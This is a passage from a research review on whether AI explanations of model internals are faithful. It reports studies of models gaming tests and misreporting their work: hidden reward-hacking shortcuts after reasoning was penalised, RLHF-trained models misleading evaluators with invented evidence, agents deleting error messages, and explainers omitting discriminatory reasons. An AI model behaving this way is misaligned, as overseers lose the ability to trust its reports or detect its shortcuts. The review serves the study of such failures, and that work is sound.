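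Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that private codes do arise in a simplified setting. The texts were stories and market scenes made by filling slots in a template, so Dingeto knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Dingeto then swapped in a second reconstructor that had never trained on that verbaliser's output. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, because the false wording carried information only for the reconstructor that had trained with it. True claims kept their effect with the new reconstructor.

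There is less sign of codes in the autoencoders that Anthropic released. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions does little harm to reconstruction. Denamganaï gave descriptions of Qwen's activations to the reconstructor from a different autoencoder, trained on Google's Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's reconstructor used them to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones as well as Qwen's own did. In the reverse test, with descriptions of Gemma's activations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's on one version of the task and 18 points worse on another, which Denamganaï could not explain. Private codes may therefore make some descriptions harder for outsiders to read, but descriptions without any code can also be of little use to readers.

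### Telling a true account from a near miss

Denamganaï measured that failure on 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, the kind of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for instance turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. A second model read the autoencoder's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account.

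The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counted as half. Since a reader can sometimes recognise rivals by their wording alone, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation to get a floor. The gain is the score's rise above that floor, as a share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, similar to the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues use.

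For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was 26%. The same judge gained nearly 100% when it read the conversation itself. But when the wrong options were true accounts of *other* conversations, the judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions let a reader recognise the right conversation, but were little help in rejecting a false account of it.

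The reconstruction reward may not be the only cause. A simple classifier that read Qwen's activations directly gained only 17%, so much of the missing detail may be absent from a single activation or hard to extract from it. Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle, a model trained without a reconstruction reward to answer questions about activations, and its answers gained 19% for Gemma. This was a rough test, because Denamganaï asked the oracle only to "describe this text", a prompt it had not been trained on.

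A second experiment examined something the conversation doesn't reveal, which is whether a hint changed the model's answer. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after seeing a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also asked each question without the hint to find out whether it had changed the answer. A classifier trained on the activations just before the model answered could partly distinguish the two cases. On general-knowledge questions, it ranked a case where the hint changed the answer above one where it didn't 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and models that read them gained at most 8%. The experiment looked only at that position, so a description of some other token might have mentioned the hint.

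In this case the activation contained at least part of the answer, but the description left it out. An auditor could miss the real reason for a loan refusal in the same way, if that reason was the postcode and the description covered only the applicant and the form.

### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that we should expect this from the reward. To reconstruct an activation, a sentence has to identify the model's state, but it doesn't have to be right about what that state does.

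Their example is a description that first lists vocabulary that activates the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and then gives a purpose, that the model has decided to deliver bad news gently. The vocabulary identifies the state, so the purpose, which characterises it, may add nothing that the reconstructor needs. If the stated purpose were instead to estimate the reader's social class, the reward would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation. A false account would earn as much as the true one if it moved the reconstruction no further from the target.

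They contrast this with an intervention test. Earlier researchers had asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal pattern for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the claim about Texas had been wrong, the intervention would probably have failed.

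Šekrst and Geld use the distinction to reinterpret the evidence in favour of autoencoders. Deletion tests showed that reconstruction depends more on true claims than on false ones, which looks like a reward for truth, but the tests covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing. False claims also help reconstruction more when they are close to the subject, which suggests that the reward is for closeness.

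Šekrst and Geld also dispute the interpretation of an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the autoencoder's description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that a stored copy of the instruction, or a simple bias towards certain answers, would respond the same way.

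That seems a fair reading of the experiment, but a strict one. "Even numbers earn a reward" would be useful and accurate information for an auditor whether or not the state counts as a belief. But Šekrst and Geld give the reward too much credit when they treat the identifying part of a description as the part that reconstruction supports. That part doesn't have to be true either. In the experiment with false summaries, nearly everything the descriptions stated about the text was wrong, yet the reconstructor could still identify which activation they stood for.

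Šekrst and Geld propose that developers test a sample of characterising claims by intervention, report them separately from identifying claims, and publish the error rate on claims that can be checked as a minimum for those that can't. They suggest starting with a test that takes little effort: edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for the claim. When the reconstruction does change, the developer can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the target's state and observe how the target behaves.

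Dingeto did something close to that first step on Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen, changing each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the method misses a lot. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real figure would be about 7.5%. Reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the whole description but collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

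### Training the target to keep facts readable

Dingeto first tried to repair the training in two ways. The first was to reward the verbaliser for making claims that affect the reconstruction. Its score on this measure rose, but only because it merged and rearranged its sentences, and a separate audit found no improvement. The second was to train the target so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This was worse, as it erased information that a simple classifier could previously read from the activations, because the reconstructor had never captured everything in them.

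The repair that worked leaves the autoencoder alone and changes the target model. In this method, called RECAP, the developer designates certain facts in advance. While the target trains, simple linear predictors try to read those facts from its activations, and the target is adjusted to make them readable. It minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is its usual error in predicting text, $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets the balance. The correct answers come from the text itself, and no written description passes between the target and the predictors, so they have no wording in which to form a code. On the template texts, verbalisers trained afterwards stated the designated facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The cost was an increase of 0.001 in the error on text.

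The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, where the statements were about whether certain words had appeared in the recent text. When a new verbaliser stated that a word had appeared, it was still right only 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the repair. A separate classifier that read the activations was much more reliable. Given one true and one false statement by the verbaliser, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

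Dingeto also tested an adversary that inserted a false word into an honest description, choosing the word that lowered the reconstruction score least. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the score's usual penalty for a lie. The classifier still ranked true statements above the lies 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it, which is no better than chance.

So RECAP does help make explanations true, but only for a list of facts, and mainly through the classifier. It gave no advantage for words outside the list. The bank could list the applicant's postcode and then check whether the loan model's activations contained it, but an auditor who had never thought of postcodes wouldn't list them. The check also wouldn't show that the model had used the postcode. In one of Dingeto's tests, altering the activation that held the listed content barely changed the model's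 behaviour. Adding the method to a finished model requires further training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of later training unless the developer keeps applying the method.

### A reader that doesn't train with the explainer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, replace the reconstructor with a reader that stays fixed. Their explainer receives the activation at the end of a short text and tries to write the text out again. A separate question-answering model, Qwen3-32B, then answers one question about the general meaning and one about a detail, using only what the explainer wrote. The reward is

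$$0.35 \times \text{meaning} + 0.35 \times \text{detail} + 0.30 \times \text{names and numbers}$$

The first two terms grade the answers against the original text. The third measures how well the names and numbers in the explainer's text match the original's. Zhao and colleagues generate eight versions of the explainer's text for each activation and use the scores for direct preference optimisation.

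Four rounds of this training raised the average score of a small explainer built on Qwen3-4B from 0.389 to 0.624 on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The best existing method in the comparison scored 0.492. In a test on 250 summaries of patients' notes, an explainer built on Llama itself invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while methods trained to answer questions directly did so in 87% to 99%.

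A fixed reader is a good defence against private codes. Qwen3-32B can already process English and is never trained on the explainer's writing, so the explanations have to be understandable without that training. The comparison with the original text also checks for truth, which the reconstruction reward does not.

But the reward didn't cause the low rate of invented names. The explainer invented names in only 6% of cases before the reward was applied, and the rate rose during training. It mostly left names out, and after training it gave the right one in 3% of cases. Its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, which is what the question-answering model achieved with no information. The share of its texts that were largely repetition rose from under 1% to 28% on the main test.

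A comparison of different rewards on a smaller model shows that the reader can answer more questions correctly from a text that is less accurate in its details, so the reader's marks alone don't establish its accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the answer about general meaning, the mark for that answer rose from 0.254 to 0.363, while the match on names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201. Adding the third term to the reward brought the match back to 0.228, still no better than before training. The main test used the same model as the training to answer and mark the questions, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model.

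A perfect score would show only that the explainer had recovered the original text. An auditor usually has that text already and wants to know what the target model did with it. The fixed reader keeps explanations readable, and the comparison with the source keeps them somewhat accurate about the input, but neither rewards the explainer for being right about the target's reasoning.

### Checking claims by other means

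Defenders of autoencoders can accept most of this, because Anthropic never claimed that the reward guarantees truth. Anthropic says it rewards reconstruction because nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones by other methods.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 as if the tool had produced it. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on it. Using a method that doesn't involve the autoencoder, the researchers then traced which internal features had contributed to the answer and found that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

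*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also provides independent evidence that descriptions reveal information that isn't in the text. The study applied Anthropic's released verbalisers, unchanged, to versions of four open models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. On identical text that contained none of the words, descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The result also supports the advice to trust what recurs, because wrong words seldom recurred.

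A source of hypotheses doesn't have to be right very often to be useful. At the rates for Opus 4.6, an auditor would find a true claim after checking about four claims about details, or fewer than two about themes. At the small Qwen control run's rate of 7.6%, the auditor would have to check about 13 claims. But these rates are for claims about the text, and nobody knows the rate for claims about reasoning.

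Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice to check works best where auditors need it least. Researchers can trace a wrong sum or find faulty training data, but when they suspect that a model is hiding a motive or has recognised a test, they have no record of the truth to compare with unless someone planted the motive. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because intervention can still refute some claims about motives, and success with planted secrets is some reason to trust the method on others. But each check takes work and helps only with the claims that somebody chooses to follow up.

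Checking claims also can't reveal what the descriptions leave out. In Denamganaï's experiment with hints, an auditor who verified every statement in all 1,095 descriptions would still not have learned that there was a hint.

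## Training experiments that reward how an account is judged

Auditors who check an explainer's claims one at a time can't tell what it left out. The developer could instead have a judge read the whole account and reward the explainer based on the verdict. In theory, an explainer rewarded only for approval can get it for twice as many models as deserve it, even from a fully rational reader. Training experiments give some idea of how much real models learn to win undeserved approval, though few of them involve explanations of how a model works.

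A judge may also give a low rating to an account that readers can use. *Self-CTRL* describes a hypothetical model which explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict every refusal and see where the model will refuse too much or too little. But a judge asked only whether the explanation is good might well mark it down because the rule is silly.

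### When people supply the reward

The most direct experiment would train an explainer of a model's internals on how well people understood or predicted the model after reading its explanations. The closest experiments with people only use their responses to choose between ready-made explanations or models, without training a model to write explanations.

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained hundreds of decision trees for tasks such as telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and kept those above a set accuracy. Machine-learning researchers then predicted the output of one tree after another for particular cases, and a tree scored well if they answered quickly. After each round, a statistical model used the times so far to pick the next tree. Response times fell over ten rounds. The search settled on trees with few branches and short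 paths for the mushroom task, and on trees with few features for a second task, predicting income from census data.

Participants read the tree itself, so the explanation could not misdescribe the model. The reward changed which model the search selected. If the bank searched this way for a loan model and required only 95% agreement with its present decisions, it could end up with a tree that contains only the income rule, and "It uses income" would be a complete description of that tree.

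A neural network is too complicated to show people directly, so Lage and colleagues' method replaces it with a small decision tree that imitates the network around one input and agrees with it there at least 90% of the time. The tree can be wrong about the network in the remaining cases, and rewarding quick answers doesn't correct those errors. Lage and colleagues tested this version only in simulation.

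*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) tested a system called Ardent, which was rewarded when people agreed with a model's answer. In the experiment, 32 volunteers classified low-resolution photographs, many of them chosen because people or neural networks often get them wrong. Each volunteer guessed, saw the model's answer, and could then click through explanations from five standard methods, such as a map of the important pixels or the most similar picture in the model's collection. For one group, Ardent learned which methods tended to make each person adopt the model's answer, and showed those first.

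Volunteers were right 72.5% of the time before they saw the model's answer, 76.1% with explanations in random order, and 83.4% with Ardent. The model was right about only half the pictures, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. The reward for agreement improved people's decisions here, but it would have made them worse if it had increased agreement far enough. One likely reason for the improvement is that Ardent had little room to mislead. It could only choose among five fixed methods, a restriction that Chan and colleagues imposed to limit manipulation, and those methods may have been more convincing when the model was right. An explainer that writes free text has no such restriction. The study was small and did not measure faithfulness.

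A third group saw only the kind of explanation they had picked as their favourite at the start. They scored 75.7%, about the same as people who got explanations at random, so what people said they liked was a poor guide to what helped them.

*Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020) comes closer to rewarding comprehension. Its system chose which explanation to show next and was rewarded for how well the recipient could predict the model. Recipients predicted better than with a baseline in two of three experiments, but not in the one that used only saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most.

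Researchers have trained models to explain other models' internals using rewards that need no human judgment. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains why a reward model, a model that scores chatbot answers, prefers one answer to another. It tests each proposed reason by intervention and trains the explainer on the results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses established interpretability methods to determine, for example, which parts of an input affected the output, and trains explainers to reproduce those findings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* first improves measured faithfulness, then uses human raters only as a check on whether the explanations still seem plausible.

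Most of the evidence on what happens when a model learns to write for a judge's approval comes from models that were explaining something else.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

The best-known experiment concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

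Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences. The second task was programming, for which they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They saw that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

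Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
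|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, wrong answers became more convincing, by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models' correctness hardly changed. Reduced effort by evaluators does not explain this, since readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most evaluators were affected, with between 71% and 90% making more mistakes after training, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

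The trained models misled people in several ways. Before training, the reading model invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and the evidence it invented was relevant. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, which led an evaluator to accept the wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was readable enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

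Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

### What the model and its judges could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found that the reading model had almost no chance of learning to answer correctly. The training software cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

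When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each model learned to give one letter about 98% of the time, "A" for some models and "B" for others. This is a sensible policy when neither the model nor the judge can determine the correct answer, and it leaves only the argument to improve.

The problem was milder in the programming task. The software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit encourages dense code, which may explain some of the loss of readability.

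Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They then removed the passage again but kept the other changes. Accuracy was now little better than chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original drop in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or some other detail of the set-up.

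Wen and colleagues replied that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that common training software also shortens them. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it follows had other help reaching a verdict.

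The critique re-ran only one of the three settings. The 24.1-point figure came from a different one, although the reward model lacked the passage there too. The critique also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. And it doesn't undermine the original finding that people who had the passage, and three minutes to consult it, accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models.

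The 2024 result is now weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training, but its flawed set-up may be the more realistic one for explainer models. A person judging a description of an activation is like the reward model without the passage, because the activation is just a list of numbers. An explainer with poor access to the target's workings is like the model with the shortened text. If neither the judge nor the explainer can find out what is true, the reward can only improve how the account sounds. The re-run is encouraging for cases where both can see the evidence, such as claims about behaviour that a judge can check by running the target again.

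### Inflation and over-justification

Most judges see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues (2024) worked out what training for such a judge's approval can do. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while a person reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages so that a failed installation looks like a success, a failure they call *deceptive inflation*. It can also fill the log with detail to prove that everything went well, even if the person would have been better off without the detail. They call this *over-justification*.

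The argument that these are the only two ways to go wrong is short. Judges sometimes overestimate how well things went and sometimes underestimate it, so on average

$$\text{judged value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

If the behaviour that the judge rates highest has a lower true value than the best behaviour, the judge must overestimate it more than the best behaviour (inflation), underestimate it less (over-justification), or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that the judge always interprets a given log the same way.

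Suppose an explainer investigates the bank's loan model by re-running old applications, and a judge scores its report. The work is worth 1 if the re-runs succeeded and 0 if they failed, and half of them fail. The judge gives a score of 0 if the report shows an error message, and otherwise 0.8, because it believes there is an 80% chance that the re-run succeeded. An explainer that reports its errors gets an average score of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. One that deletes them gets 0.8, though its work is worth 0.5 on average either way. Counting underestimates as 0, deleting the errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 0.4, because the half of the work that failed now scores 0.8.

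Now suppose the re-runs always succeed. A plain report still scores only 0.8, because the judge can't be sure. The explainer could add a full transcript that removes all doubt but leaves no room for the postcode rule. Omitting the rule lowers the report's true value from 1 to 0.9, yet its score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Nothing in the new report is false and the judge's estimate is exactly right, but the explanation is less useful to the reader than the plain report was.

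A developer who looks only for false statements will miss over-justification, because it contains none. It could be common among explainers with a length limit, since every sentence that proves a point the judge already half believes replaces one about something the judge hasn't thought of.

The inflated score depends on the judge not realizing that the explainer deleted its errors. A Bayesian reader who knew this would treat a report with no errors as a 50% chance of success and score it accordingly. Reward models don't adjust for such deletions by themselves, because developers usually train them on verdicts about earlier outputs and then leave them unchanged. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who models exactly what the judge sees and believes can sometimes recover the right reward from the same verdicts. In other cases, several different rewards fit the verdicts, and collecting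 more verdicts wouldn't identify the right one.

### Rewarding changes of mind

Other researchers have openly optimised models for persuasion, which gives an idea of what happens when the reward doesn't depend on accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They measured how far people's opinions moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

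In the most effective form of training tested, a reward model learned to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and the chatbot used it to choose among several candidate replies. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

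That doesn't establish that people found the false claims more convincing than true ones. The persuasive models made more factual claims in each conversation, and a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones. Either cause would lead an explainer to make more false claims. The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder also gains by naming a specific king when it can't tell which king is right, and a reward for approval would strengthen that tendency if readers find detail persuasive.

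The analogy is loose in other ways too. A reader's beliefs about the target model can be scored for accuracy, but a political opinion has no correct value. The participants also expected an argument, and someone who asks for an explanation may be less on guard. The study is most useful as a guide to the extreme case, where the reward depends only on changing the reader's mind.

### Penalising what an account admits

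*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case closer to self-explanation. Developers read Gemini's written reasoning to see what the model is doing. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code only to pass the tests. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

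The underlying analysis is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Counting suspicious words would have shown a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

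This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

A judge can have the same effect without any accident. Suppose the bank's compliance officer rates explanations of loan decisions and gives low marks to any that mention postcodes, since the bank isn't supposed to use them. The loan model can raise its marks by no longer using postcodes or by no longer mentioning them, and the second may require a much smaller change to the model. Hase and Potts got the opposite result because their reward depended on whether a reader could tell that a cue had influenced the answer, so admitting the influence raised the reward.

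Google's answer is to avoid penalising anything a model writes in its reasoning. The developer of an explainer can't do this, because the explainer's text is what is being trained. But the developer can avoid lowering the explainer's reward because the target behaved badly. The bank could test the loan model directly for postcode use and penalise it for that, then give the explainer full marks for reporting it.

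## Experiments on whether people can tell informative from misleading explanations

An explainer gains less from leaving things out or making them up if its readers notice and discount what it writes. Researchers have tested whether people notice, often by giving them explanations with faults the researchers already knew about.

### Matching the decisions while hiding the reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a case similar to the bank's hidden postcode rule. They used American data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail, and asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of facts it should not use, while earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list of facts it should. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored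 jail terms and missed court dates. Under one of its rules, a Black man who paid no rent was "risky".

They also wrote three explanations of this model as lists of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
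|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between students who saw race and gender in the rules and those who didn't is too large to be chance. The students' reasons also centred on those two features. The researchers had warned everyone that the rules described correlations, not causes, but people evidently still treated the listed features as the model's reasons.

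An explanation can agree with a model this often and still hide what matters because facts about people are correlated. If two features always go together, like high incomes and permanent contracts in the loan example, an explanation can name the wrong one and still match every decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani extend this to imperfect correlations. Let $e$ be how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and $r$ how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the forbidden features. Let $a$ be the extra disagreement that comes from explaining the substitute without those features. Some explanation that hides the forbidden features then disagrees with the real model in at most

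$$e + 2r + a$$

of cases. The $r$ counts twice because the proof goes from the real model to the substitute and back. If the bank could reproduce 98% of its decisions without postcodes, because rent and commuting costs largely reveal where people live, and $e$ and $a$ were both 1%, an explanation that never mentioned postcodes could still match at least 94% of decisions.

The students had only the explanation to go on, so the experiment doesn't show that they were careless. Six other students could question the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that readers do better when they choose the questions.

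Readers can also miss a discriminatory rule when every detail they see is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 paid participants a model that predicted who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass. All participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's scores and the real results of similar candidates.

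People given the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and were more satisfied with the explanations. They also had more trust than people given the least detail. Only one of four questions about perceived fairness showed a significant difference. In the group given the least detail, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. Eight predictions gave people little chance of finding it, but the extra detail seems to have made them less inclined to look.

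### Good reasons for wrong answers

Language models can also argue for a wrong answer on request. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense and had models defend the second-best answer. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, ChatGPT argued for "trouble" rather than the official answer, "control". Three online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's.

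All three increases were statistically significant, but the starting ratings differ by up to 0.78, more than the largest increase. They should be about equal, because workers gave them before reading anything by the model. The workers also agreed poorly with each other. Only GPT-4's effect looks large enough to take seriously.

Ajwani and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo search the explanations for ten persuasive tactics. The figures below are for GPT-4's explanations. In the second task, GPT-4 had to argue that one sentence didn't follow from another even though it did.

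| Tactic | Common sense | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Playing up the answer's advantages over its rivals | 90% | 37% |
| Selective evidence | 79% | 55% |
| Selective presentation of facts | 67% | 49% |
| Building a detailed scenario | 63% | 24% |
| Reframing the question | 48% | 93% |
| Manipulating confidence, for example by sounding certain | 38% | 78% |
| Logical fallacies | 11% | 6% |
| Appeal to authority | 5% | 1% |
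| Complex inference | 4% | 9% |
| Evidence by analogy | 2% | 1% |

The instructions probably produced some of these tactics, because they told the models to argue that the chosen answer was "definitely correct" and the others wrong. Ajwani and colleagues expect explanations of right answers to contain the same tactics, but they didn't test this. If they're right, readers can't use the tactics to spot a wrong answer. Checking the facts may not help much either, because workers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. The models seem to have misled people more by choosing which facts to present than by inventing facts.

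*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT, 2025) compared deceptive explanations with honest ones. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons moved the ratings by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, which increased each effect by a little over 40%.

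Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it doesn't establish that false reasons are more convincing in themselves, because someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

Participants had some defence against bad logic. When a deceptive explanation of a false headline didn't support its own verdict, they believed the headline 0.35 points less than when it did. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Checking the logic would not help the bank's auditor, since "the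 model refused this applicant because their income was low" is a logical explanation even if the model actually based the refusal on a postcode.

Models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 can persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. AI moved their opinions on British policies 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and it raised charitable giving by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how much listeners thought their partner had made things up.

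### Predicting the model's next answer

The next group of studies used models' ordinary explanations, which were not meant to mislead readers. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that most Moroccans are Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no.

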